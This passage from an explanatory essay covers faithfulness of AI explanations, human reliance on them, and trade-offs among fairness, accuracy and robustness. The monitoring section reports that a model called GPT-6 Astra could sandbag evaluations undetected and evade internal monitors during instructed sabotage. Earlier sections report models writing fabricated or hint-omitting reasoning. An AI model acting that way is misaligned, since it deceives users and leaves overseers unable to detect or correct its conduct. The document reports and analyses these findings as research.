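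Reasoning models still did much better than earlier ordinary models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary model built on the same base. But when models changed their answers after a user asked "Are you sure?", almost none gave the user's doubt as the reason.

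Chua and Evans think training may explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 earned rewards mainly for correct answers, whereas developers often train ordinary models with a second model that rates the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the rater, it preferred responses that didn't mention the hint. If this happens in real training, rewarding convincing reasoning may make it more convincing but less faithful.

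### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models, without artificial hints, answered "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning for each. At least one chain of reasoning must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was justifying "yes" rather than comparing X and Y. The paper also found cases in which a model's reasoning contained nothing false but omitted something important to its decision. Interpretability tools gave no advantage in the paper's own evaluation of explanations for a small reasoning model.

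Looking inside a model can still reveal that a particular explanation was made up. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku made up steps to support an answer it had been given. In one example, a user asked for five times the cosine of a large number and said he had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. Its internal activity showed that it worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer, but it wrote the steps in the usual order, as if it had calculated the cosine first.

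Written steps matter more when a model can't solve the problem without them. Researchers can test their influence by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that the steps influence the answer more on problems that need more computation, and in models trained for reasoning. A large model may already have its answer to an easy question before it writes out its reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning can leave the answer unchanged. People may therefore learn the least from a model's reasoning when they want to know why it gave a quick, easy answer.

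### GPT-6 Astra and monitoring

A model's written reasoning can expose misbehaviour even if it is sometimes unfaithful. If a model writes that it plans to delete the logs, an overseer can stop it without a complete account of its computation. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect what a model is doing from what it writes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The longer system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. It could also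 sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These qualifications are reasonable, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the monitor detects less. Suppose a model attempts sabotage on one task in 100, and a monitor reading its reasoning detects 80 per cent of those attempts. If the monitor finds nothing wrong on a task, the chance of sabotage is about one in 500. If it detects only 40 per cent of attempts, that chance is about one in 170.

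Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking this approach further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

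### People also misreport their reasons

Hinton said that people who have to explain a gut feeling make up a story. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but they chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

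In another experiment, some people memorised word pairs that included "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent. This roughly doubled the share who said "Tide". They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it, and hardly ever mentioned the word pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what would influence participants in several of their experiments. The guesses closely matched the reasons participants gave, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and choose a cause that seems plausible. A language model trained on human writing has also learned many plausible reasons it could give.

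People can sometimes explain their choices better with help. In a related experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, people noticed the swap 80 per cent of the time if an interviewer had first guided them through a careful description of how they chose.

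These findings don't excuse inaccurate explanations from AI. Because people misreport their reasons, courts and employers also look for other evidence. A manager accused of discrimination can't clear herself by sincerely saying that she never considers race, since a lawyer can compare the people she hired with those she rejected. This kind of check is much easier with a model, because a tester can give it the same application a thousand times, changing only the name. A manager would remember the first application when she read the second.

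Whether an explanation must give the actual cause of a decision also depends on why someone wants it. When a judge explains a ruling, lawyers can examine whether the law supports it, even if she really ruled that way because she was in a bad mood. A mathematical proof written by a model may be valid however the model found it. But someone who wants to know whether a lender's model discriminated, or how it will treat the next applicant, needs to know what actually caused the decision, not just a good argument for it.

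### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is useful only if it improves someone's judgement. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and you would have been wrong, and ignoring it when it is wrong and you were right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 1994 experiment that gave people information about how an expert system worked. The information helped them estimate the system's reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

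Ribeiro and colleagues had more encouraging results with LIME. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers. Ten students trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the answers rose from 12 to 25. The test was small, the classifier's fault was obvious, and the students had all studied machine learning. The test also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would have made the students suspicious of a good one too.

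A much larger study found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its prediction.

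People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting what the model would say. But they did not follow its advice more closely than others did, and people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's large errors. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed how odd the apartment was.

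This is consistent with the asthma case, where the doctors knew a lot about pneumonia and had time to study the model before anyone used it. The participants in the apartment study were ordinary people looking at one case after another. A readable model may therefore be much more useful to an expert who inspects it once than to a busy person who consults it all day.

### Explanations and team accuracy

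People often hope for what researchers call complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help achieve it. Participants either judged whether product reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

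Accuracy alone can hide this effect. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person who rejects its answer gives the opposite one:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the person accepts | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers the person accepts | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Questions the person gets right | 70 | 76 |

In these invented figures, explanations improve the person's accuracy by six points, and a company could truthfully advertise that. But she now catches only four of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of ten. She defers to the AI more, which helps here because the AI is usually right, and she would have been even more accurate if she had accepted everything it said.

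Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

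The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved language models like today's. Complementarity is also an incomplete goal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two very inaccurate partners can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together, and that the average can hide worse results for some groups. A hospital may reasonably keep a radiologist involved because she can be held accountable for the decision, even if the network would be more accurate alone.

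### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can explain any answer in clear prose, even a wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reported that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

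*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers if the response included sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions gave people something to check, which a smooth explanation alone did not.

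The same idea may explain when other kinds of explanation work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking took nearly as much work as solving the maze, people tended to accept the answer without checking.

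### How seldom researchers ask people

Studies like these are rare compared with the number of methods said to make AI understandable. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms such as "user evaluation", and just 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, included tests of an explanation on people.

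This is probably an underestimate, because the search would have missed user studies that weren't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. The 18,254 papers may also include many that don't propose a method of explanation. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences found user tests in about one in five. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their claims on people.

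Many of the tests they did find were weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many tests asked participants little more than whether the explanation was clear, or compared the explanation with an obviously bad one. The apartment study suggests that people can find an explanation clear and still be no better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

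### When an explanation only persuades

Trust in a system is warranted when it depends on whether the system is actually trustworthy. An explanation contributes to warranted trust if it would have looked different had the system gone wrong, and the reader would have noticed the difference. For example, if LIME correctly highlights snow in a picture of a wolf, a student can see that the classifier is using the wrong evidence. An edge-like saliency map looks just as good for a ruined network, so any trust it creates is unwarranted, even if the network is excellent.

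An explanation can also help without being faithful. A network might mark a suspicious area on a mammogram for reasons unrelated to how it calculated its score. If the radiologist looks there and sees a tumour, she has good grounds for her diagnosis. Her trust rests on what she saw, so it does not carry over to an image where the network reports a tumour too faint for her to see.

Explanations can persuade people even with very little content. Malin Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that people's trust was similar whether a nutrition adviser gave them real explanations or ones that contained no information. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference, but its design is worth copying.

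A hospital could run such a test on mammograms with known diagnoses, including some that the network got wrong. One group of radiologists would see only the network's scores, a second would also see its real explanation maps, and a third would see the scores with maps from a network with random weights. If the real maps help, radiologists who see them should reject more of the wrong scores without rejecting more of the right ones. If the random network's maps make radiologists just as confident, the real maps may only make the scores look more convincing.

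## How accuracy, fairness, interpretability and robustness relate

A company that improves a neural network that reads mammograms in one respect may make it worse in another. For example, training the network to withstand tampered images usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal ones. Governments and standards bodies have published lists of properties that a trustworthy AI system should have, but a system can't always have all of them at once.

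### What the official lists require

A group of experts appointed by the European Commission drew up the best-known list. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), its seven requirements are human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also has seven. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system gives valid and reliable results, is safe, withstands attacks and mishaps, is open about how it works and who answers for it, can be explained and interpreted, protects privacy, and is fair. (NIST is currently revising the framework.)

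ISO/IEC (2022), a joint publication of two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet the expectations of the people concerned in a verifiable way. The relevant characteristics depend on the context, and the publication lists examples.

| | EU experts | NIST | ISO/IEC examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of robustness and safety | Part of validity and reliability | Yes |
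| Robustness | Yes | Part of validity and reliability | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability | Part of transparency | Yes | Only transparency |

NIST is the most explicit about conflicts between these properties. It treats validity and reliability as necessary for the others, and warns that accuracy can conflict with robustness, and interpretability with privacy or accuracy. It adds that measuring a trade-off is not enough to determine how to resolve it. The EU guidelines also accept that requirements can conflict, and ask developers to document their choices and to abandon a design if no acceptable compromise exists. None of these sources offers a way to combine the properties into an overall measure, and an earlier overview, ISO/IEC (2020), explicitly leaves out levels of trustworthiness.

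The EU's AI Act turns much of the experts' list into legal duties for high-risk systems. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret the Act to mean that a system is trustworthy in a particular use if it keeps meeting requirements set in advance. They want developers to track several properties through each update, because overall performance can stay level while results for one group of patients get worse.

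The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to part of this approach. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, it argues that eliminating bias is not feasible, because definitions of fairness conflict, and that policymakers have to choose which biases to accept and defend the choice in public. The dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use, is an example of conflicting definitions of fairness.

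### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
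|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row. About 60 per cent of flagged defendants in both groups had reoffended, so Northpointe argued that a judge had no reason to read a flag differently depending on the defendant's race. ProPublica agreed with that figure but still thought the errors unfair.

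The data are flawed because ProPublica kept some people it had followed for less than two years, but only if they had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes the first and last rows of the table but hardly affects the middle two. Each of those covers only people who reoffended or only people who didn't, so the size of the other group doesn't affect it.

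### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they were almost bound to disagree, using four quantities for each group:

```
p    share of the group who reoffend (the base rate)
PPV  positive predictive value: of those flagged, the share who reoffend
FPR  false positive rate: of those who do not reoffend, the share flagged
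FNR  false negative rate: of those who reoffend, the share not flagged
```

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

```
FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)
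```

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them, and since a fifth of its flags are wrong, it also flags 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, only 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 who don't, a false positive rate of 0.05. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, a person who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

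Any adjustment that fixes this makes the tool worse in another way. If the higher rate were cut to 0.05 and the PPV stayed at 0.8, the tool could wrongly flag only 25 people in that group and so could correctly flag only 100. It would then miss 80 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 20 per cent in the other group.

To show the effect of the unequal rates, Chouldechova imagines a court that gives every flagged defendant the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If the range is 6 to 18 months, the COMPAS error rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. If officials used the flag to offer help instead, the same error rates would direct more unneeded help to Black defendants.

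### When the conflict disappears

Under the formula, all three measures can match if the base rates match or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

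A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. Then:

```
p = p·a + (1 − p)·b,   which is the same as   p(1 − a + b) = b
```

If a and b are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, this can hold only when b is 0 and a is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human judge who estimates probabilities, a readable list of rules, and a neural network.

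### Whether all the measures define fairness

Some philosophers reply that the theorem is less troubling than it looks, because unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) by imagining people in two rooms who each toss a coin of known bias. Suppose each room has 100 people. In room A, 50 people have coins that land heads 80 per cent of the time, and 50 have coins that land heads 20 per cent of the time. In room B, 20 people have the first kind of coin and 80 have the second. Someone predicts heads for everyone whose coin favours heads and tails for everyone else.

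A prediction of heads comes true 80 per cent of the time in both rooms, but the error rates differ. Among people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 20 per cent in room A and 6 per cent in room B. Among those whose coins land heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 20 per cent in room A and 50 per cent in room B. This resembles the COMPAS pattern, yet the predictor uses exactly the right information about every coin and ignores the rooms. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, and that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria it might require.

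The example shows that different error rates can arise without anyone doing wrong, but it is less clear that courts resemble the rooms. Nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending, and the data use arrest as the measure of reoffending. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overestimating how many crimes Black defendants commit.

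Calibration isn't enough by itself either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a lender that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their credit histories. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the lender can still use them to turn away reliable Black applicants who live in poorer areas. An auditor would need to ask which information the lender left out, because comparing error rates won't show it.

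Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Choosing a measure therefore requires an argument about how the scores will be used. Calibration is important when officials compare people by their scores. False positive rates matter more when a flag can put somebody in jail, because the people flagged wrongly have done nothing further to deserve it.

### What equal error rates cost, and when they cost nothing

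In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated how equalising false positive rates for Black and white defendants would affect violent crime in Broward County. They supposed that a court detains the 30 per cent of defendants it considers most dangerous. Equalising the rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 per cent, because the court would have to detain some low-risk people and release some riskier ones. Whether to accept that increase is a question about justice and public safety, and the victims of the additional crimes may live in the same neighbourhoods as the people the change protects.

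Accuracy and fairness conflict much less when a system does badly for one group because its developers neglected that group. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. One program was wrong for 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. After the study, the companies released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. A mammogram network that misses tumours in dense tissue may have the same kind of fault, and more training images of dense tissue could make it both fairer and more accurate. But if dense tissue hides some tumours from X-rays, part of the gap will remain until the hospital uses another kind of scan.

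### Accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, contains the best-known argument that making a classifier more robust must make it less accurate. They invented a task in which a classifier has to tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong input matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of ten thousand weak inputs is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1.

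A single weak input predicts the class barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 identifies it more than 99 per cent of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on them. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can make the weak inputs indicate the wrong class just as strongly. The same shift is too small to flip the strong input.

This is true of any classifier, however it is designed. On normal data the strong input is misleading in 5 per cent of cases. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can get at most 1 per cent of all cases wrong, so it must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of the misleading cases. Under attack, 95 per cent of cases look exactly like those misleading ones, because the strong input points one way and the weak inputs the other. The classifier will again follow the weak inputs at least four-fifths of the time, but they will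 now be wrong, so it can get at most about 19 per cent of cases right. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

The proof is sound, but it concerns an invented task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether real pictures force the same choice. In a standard collection of small images in ten classes, they found that even the most similar pair from different classes had a pixel that differed by about 21 per cent of its range. The usual attack changes each pixel by only about 3 per cent. Changes that small can't turn one of these images into another from a different class, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off to existing training methods.

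That shows that a suitable classifier exists for the pictures in the collection, but not that training can find one that also works on new pictures. Six years of work have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The most robust model that Bunzel lists for this kind of image classifies 93.6 per cent of normal pictures correctly, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99 per cent. Some of its failures under attack may be unavoidable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that people also get only about 90 per cent of attacked pictures right, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

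When conditions change by accident, accuracy and robustness usually go together. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those that did better on familiar data generally did better on new data too. The relation was weaker for some artificially degraded images and for slides of tumour tissue from different hospitals. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the more accurate of two networks will work better with its new scanner.

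Whether to give up some accuracy for robustness depends on which changes in its inputs the system must handle. A hospital whose images nobody tampers with may reasonably let its model use weak patterns, since they help it detect more cancers. The makers of a spam filter would be unwise to do the same, because spammers alter their messages to get past it.

### Robustness and fairness

Adversarial training can also distribute its benefits unevenly. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a network in this way on the same ten-class collection, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class:

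| | Cars | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Right on normal pictures | 93% | 65% |
| Right under attack | 67% | 17% |

Ordinary training produced smaller differences between classes. Cats look more like dogs than cars look like anything else in the collection, so the network has less room to separate cats from similar classes. When training adds a safety margin around every picture, the classes that look most alike lose the most accuracy. The average shows a good deal of robustness gained for a modest loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that most of the loss fell on a few classes.

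In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Vedant Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) found that photographs of people from some groups lay closer to a network's decision boundary than others, which made it easier for an attacker to change the network's answer for those groups. A network could be equally accurate across groups on normal images and still expose one group to much more risk. Xu and colleagues reduced the differences in robustness between classes by giving the weakest classes more weight during training, so uneven robustness isn't inevitable. Developers have to measure robustness for each group to find these differences.

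### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that simplifying a model can harm fairness, even though it lets anyone see which facts the model uses. They consider a model that ranks people for something desirable, such as a loan, and treats people who differ in relevant ways as identical. They assume that the disadvantaged group has fewer people with the most favourable records, and that group membership predicts nothing once the full record is known.

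Suppose that 400 applicants have long credit histories, and a simple rule looks at nothing else. Applicants who always paid their rent on time repay a loan 95 per cent of the time, and the others 80 per cent, whichever group they belong to:

| | Paid rent on time | Did not | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 150 | 50 | 91% |
| Disadvantaged group | 50 | 150 | 84% |

If a lender looked at rent, knowing an applicant's group would add no information. Under the simple rule, the lender sees only credit histories and finds that the disadvantaged group repays less often. The rule therefore gives the lender a financial reason to discriminate against all the group's members, including the 50 who always paid on time.

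Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that for every simple rule of this kind, some more complicated rule is both more efficient and more equitable. If the lender can make only 200 loans and draws lots, each group gets 100, and the lender can expect 175 repayments. The obvious improvement, using rent records for everybody, raises expected repayments to 190 but cuts the disadvantaged group's loans to 50. To improve on both counts, the lender could first approve the 50 disadvantaged applicants with good rent records and then draw lots for the other 150 loans. On average, the disadvantaged group would get about 114 loans, and 177 of the 200 borrowers would repay. This rule treats applicants differently according to group, which the law often forbids in lending, so a lender may not be allowed to use the better rule that the theorem proves exists.

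Secrecy makes unfairness hard to investigate. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* pointed out that, because the COMPAS formula was secret, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the difference between Black and white defendants. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that ProPublica had mishandled the effect of age, and that COMPAS might not depend on race once age was treated properly. They had to reconstruct part of the formula from the data, whereas anyone could have settled the point by reading a published formula. The debate continued in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), with representatives of the company that developed COMPAS taking part.

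Reading a formula does not reveal every kind of bias, however. The three rules for predicting rearrest never mention race, but they use earlier offences, and a reader of the rules can't see whether police recorded those offences evenly. An auditor needs records of outcomes for each group to find a disparity, and a readable model then helps her work out where the disparity comes from.

### Measurements in language models

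A language model has no single list of inputs, and people use it for many different tasks, so researchers have to study these relations one task at a time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. In simple tests, instructing the models to avoid discrimination removed racial and gender differences in interview rates. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

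The models' fairness was therefore not robust, and a company that relied on the simple test would have missed the problem. In models whose weights are public, Karvonen and Marks then found the internal directions that represented race and gender, and neutralised them. This usually brought the difference below one percentage point, and always below 2.5, with little effect on the models' other abilities. Here, interpretability improved fairness with almost no loss of accuracy. The result covers only hiring decisions in a few open models, and other tasks may need the information that this method removes.

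*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such tasks. American military draft law applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats both the same will describe the law wrongly. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions, some of which called for treating groups differently and some for treating them alike. They found that common ways of reducing bias could make the answers worse, though a developer who measured only equal treatment would record an improvement.

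More capable models aren't automatically more robust either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models of many sizes that had received no safety training, and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Larger models learned from fewer examples when the researchers trained them against attacks, but attackers who used more computing power still succeeded more often.

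### Criteria and evidence

The official lists put all these properties side by side, although they bear on trust in different ways. Suppose a hospital has a readable mammogram model and a scrambled copy that nobody can follow but that gives every possible image the same score as the original does. The hospital would know much more about the readable model, but both would find and miss the same cancers. If trustworthiness is the capacity to do what someone trusts the system to do, in this case find cancers, the two are equally trustworthy. Interpretability gives the hospital evidence of that capacity but is not part of it.

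Accuracy is part of the capacity itself, so a network that finds fewer cancers has less of that capacity. Robustness is also part of the capacity when the contract, the behaviour people expect the system to maintain, covers changed conditions. Robustness to conditions the contract doesn't cover can still be evidence about the capacity. For example, a network that fails on slightly blurred pictures that the hospital will never use may be relying on fine patterns that a new scanner could remove.

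How fairness affects trust depends on who is trusting the network. A hospital that wants to find as many cancers as possible may get what it expects from a network that does badly on dense tissue. But a woman with dense tissue expects the network to work for her, and she never agreed to a contract that left her out. The company can't solve this by promising only good average performance, because hospitals have duties to their patients regardless. Fairness is therefore part of being trustworthy for most systems that affect people, but how to measure it depends on the use.

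The ISO/IEC definition requires a system to meet expectations verifiably, so a network that would never fail but that nobody could check is not trustworthy. This suits buyers, who can't do much with qualities they can't check. The definition doesn't make interpretability essential, because ISO/IEC counts measurement and other objective evidence as verification, and a good trial provides both. NIST takes a middle position, that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or fair, but it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

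Interpretability matters less as evidence when tests can establish more without it. The breast-screening trial in Sweden compared patients' outcomes directly, so interpreting the network would have added less. Interpretation would add much more for a language model that can tell when it is being tested, because good test results may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### The right to reasons

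People affected by a decision provide the best counterexample to the view that interpretability is useful only as evidence about a model. Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan, and everybody, including her, already knows for certain that the lender's model is accurate and fair. She needs no more evidence about the model, but she may still want to know why she was refused, so that she can correct a mistake in her file, change what she can, or argue that the reason is a bad one. She could find out from a readable model, but not from a scrambled copy of it that makes the same decisions.

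Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have little choice about dealing with courts, employers and lenders, and need to understand the rules these institutions apply in order to plan their lives and defend themselves. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, similarly argued that a judge had violated his rights by considering his COMPAS score when Loomis could not examine the formula. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal, partly because he could check the answers used to calculate the score and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But he could not learn from those answers how much each one counted.

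The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law also entitled an Austrian woman to an intelligible account of how an automated credit check had used her data. A phone company had refused her a contract costing about ten euros a month after the check. The court held that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

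A defender of opaque models can answer that the duty to explain a decision falls on the lender, not the model, and that the lender can often meet it without understanding the model's internal workings. The lender can change one fact about the applicant at a time, rerun the model, and report what would have led to a different decision, such as an extra 3,000 euros of income. This information is true and useful, and it is available for any model that can be rerun with different inputs. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be sufficient.

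These reports are incomplete, though, because many different changes might have reversed the refusal, and the lender decides which one to mention. If a different postcode would also have got her the loan, her postcode gives her much stronger grounds for complaint than her income does, but the lender has a strong incentive to mention her income instead. Even a complete list of such changes would only describe how the model behaves, without explaining why her postcode should count against her, which is what she would have to dispute in an appeal.

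The counterexample succeeds for systems that people trust to make decisions they can answer for. A system that leaves a lender unable to give honest reasons fails at part of its job, however accurate it is. The case is weaker for the mammogram network. A woman who doubts her result can ask a radiologist to re-examine the image and give independent medical reasons, so nobody has to defend the network's score.

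A readable model does not guarantee acceptable reasons, either. Under the three rules for predicting rearrest, a court could tell a 19-year-old man with no record that it predicted his arrest from his age and sex. The explanation would be completely accurate, and his lawyer would know to object to the use of those two facts.
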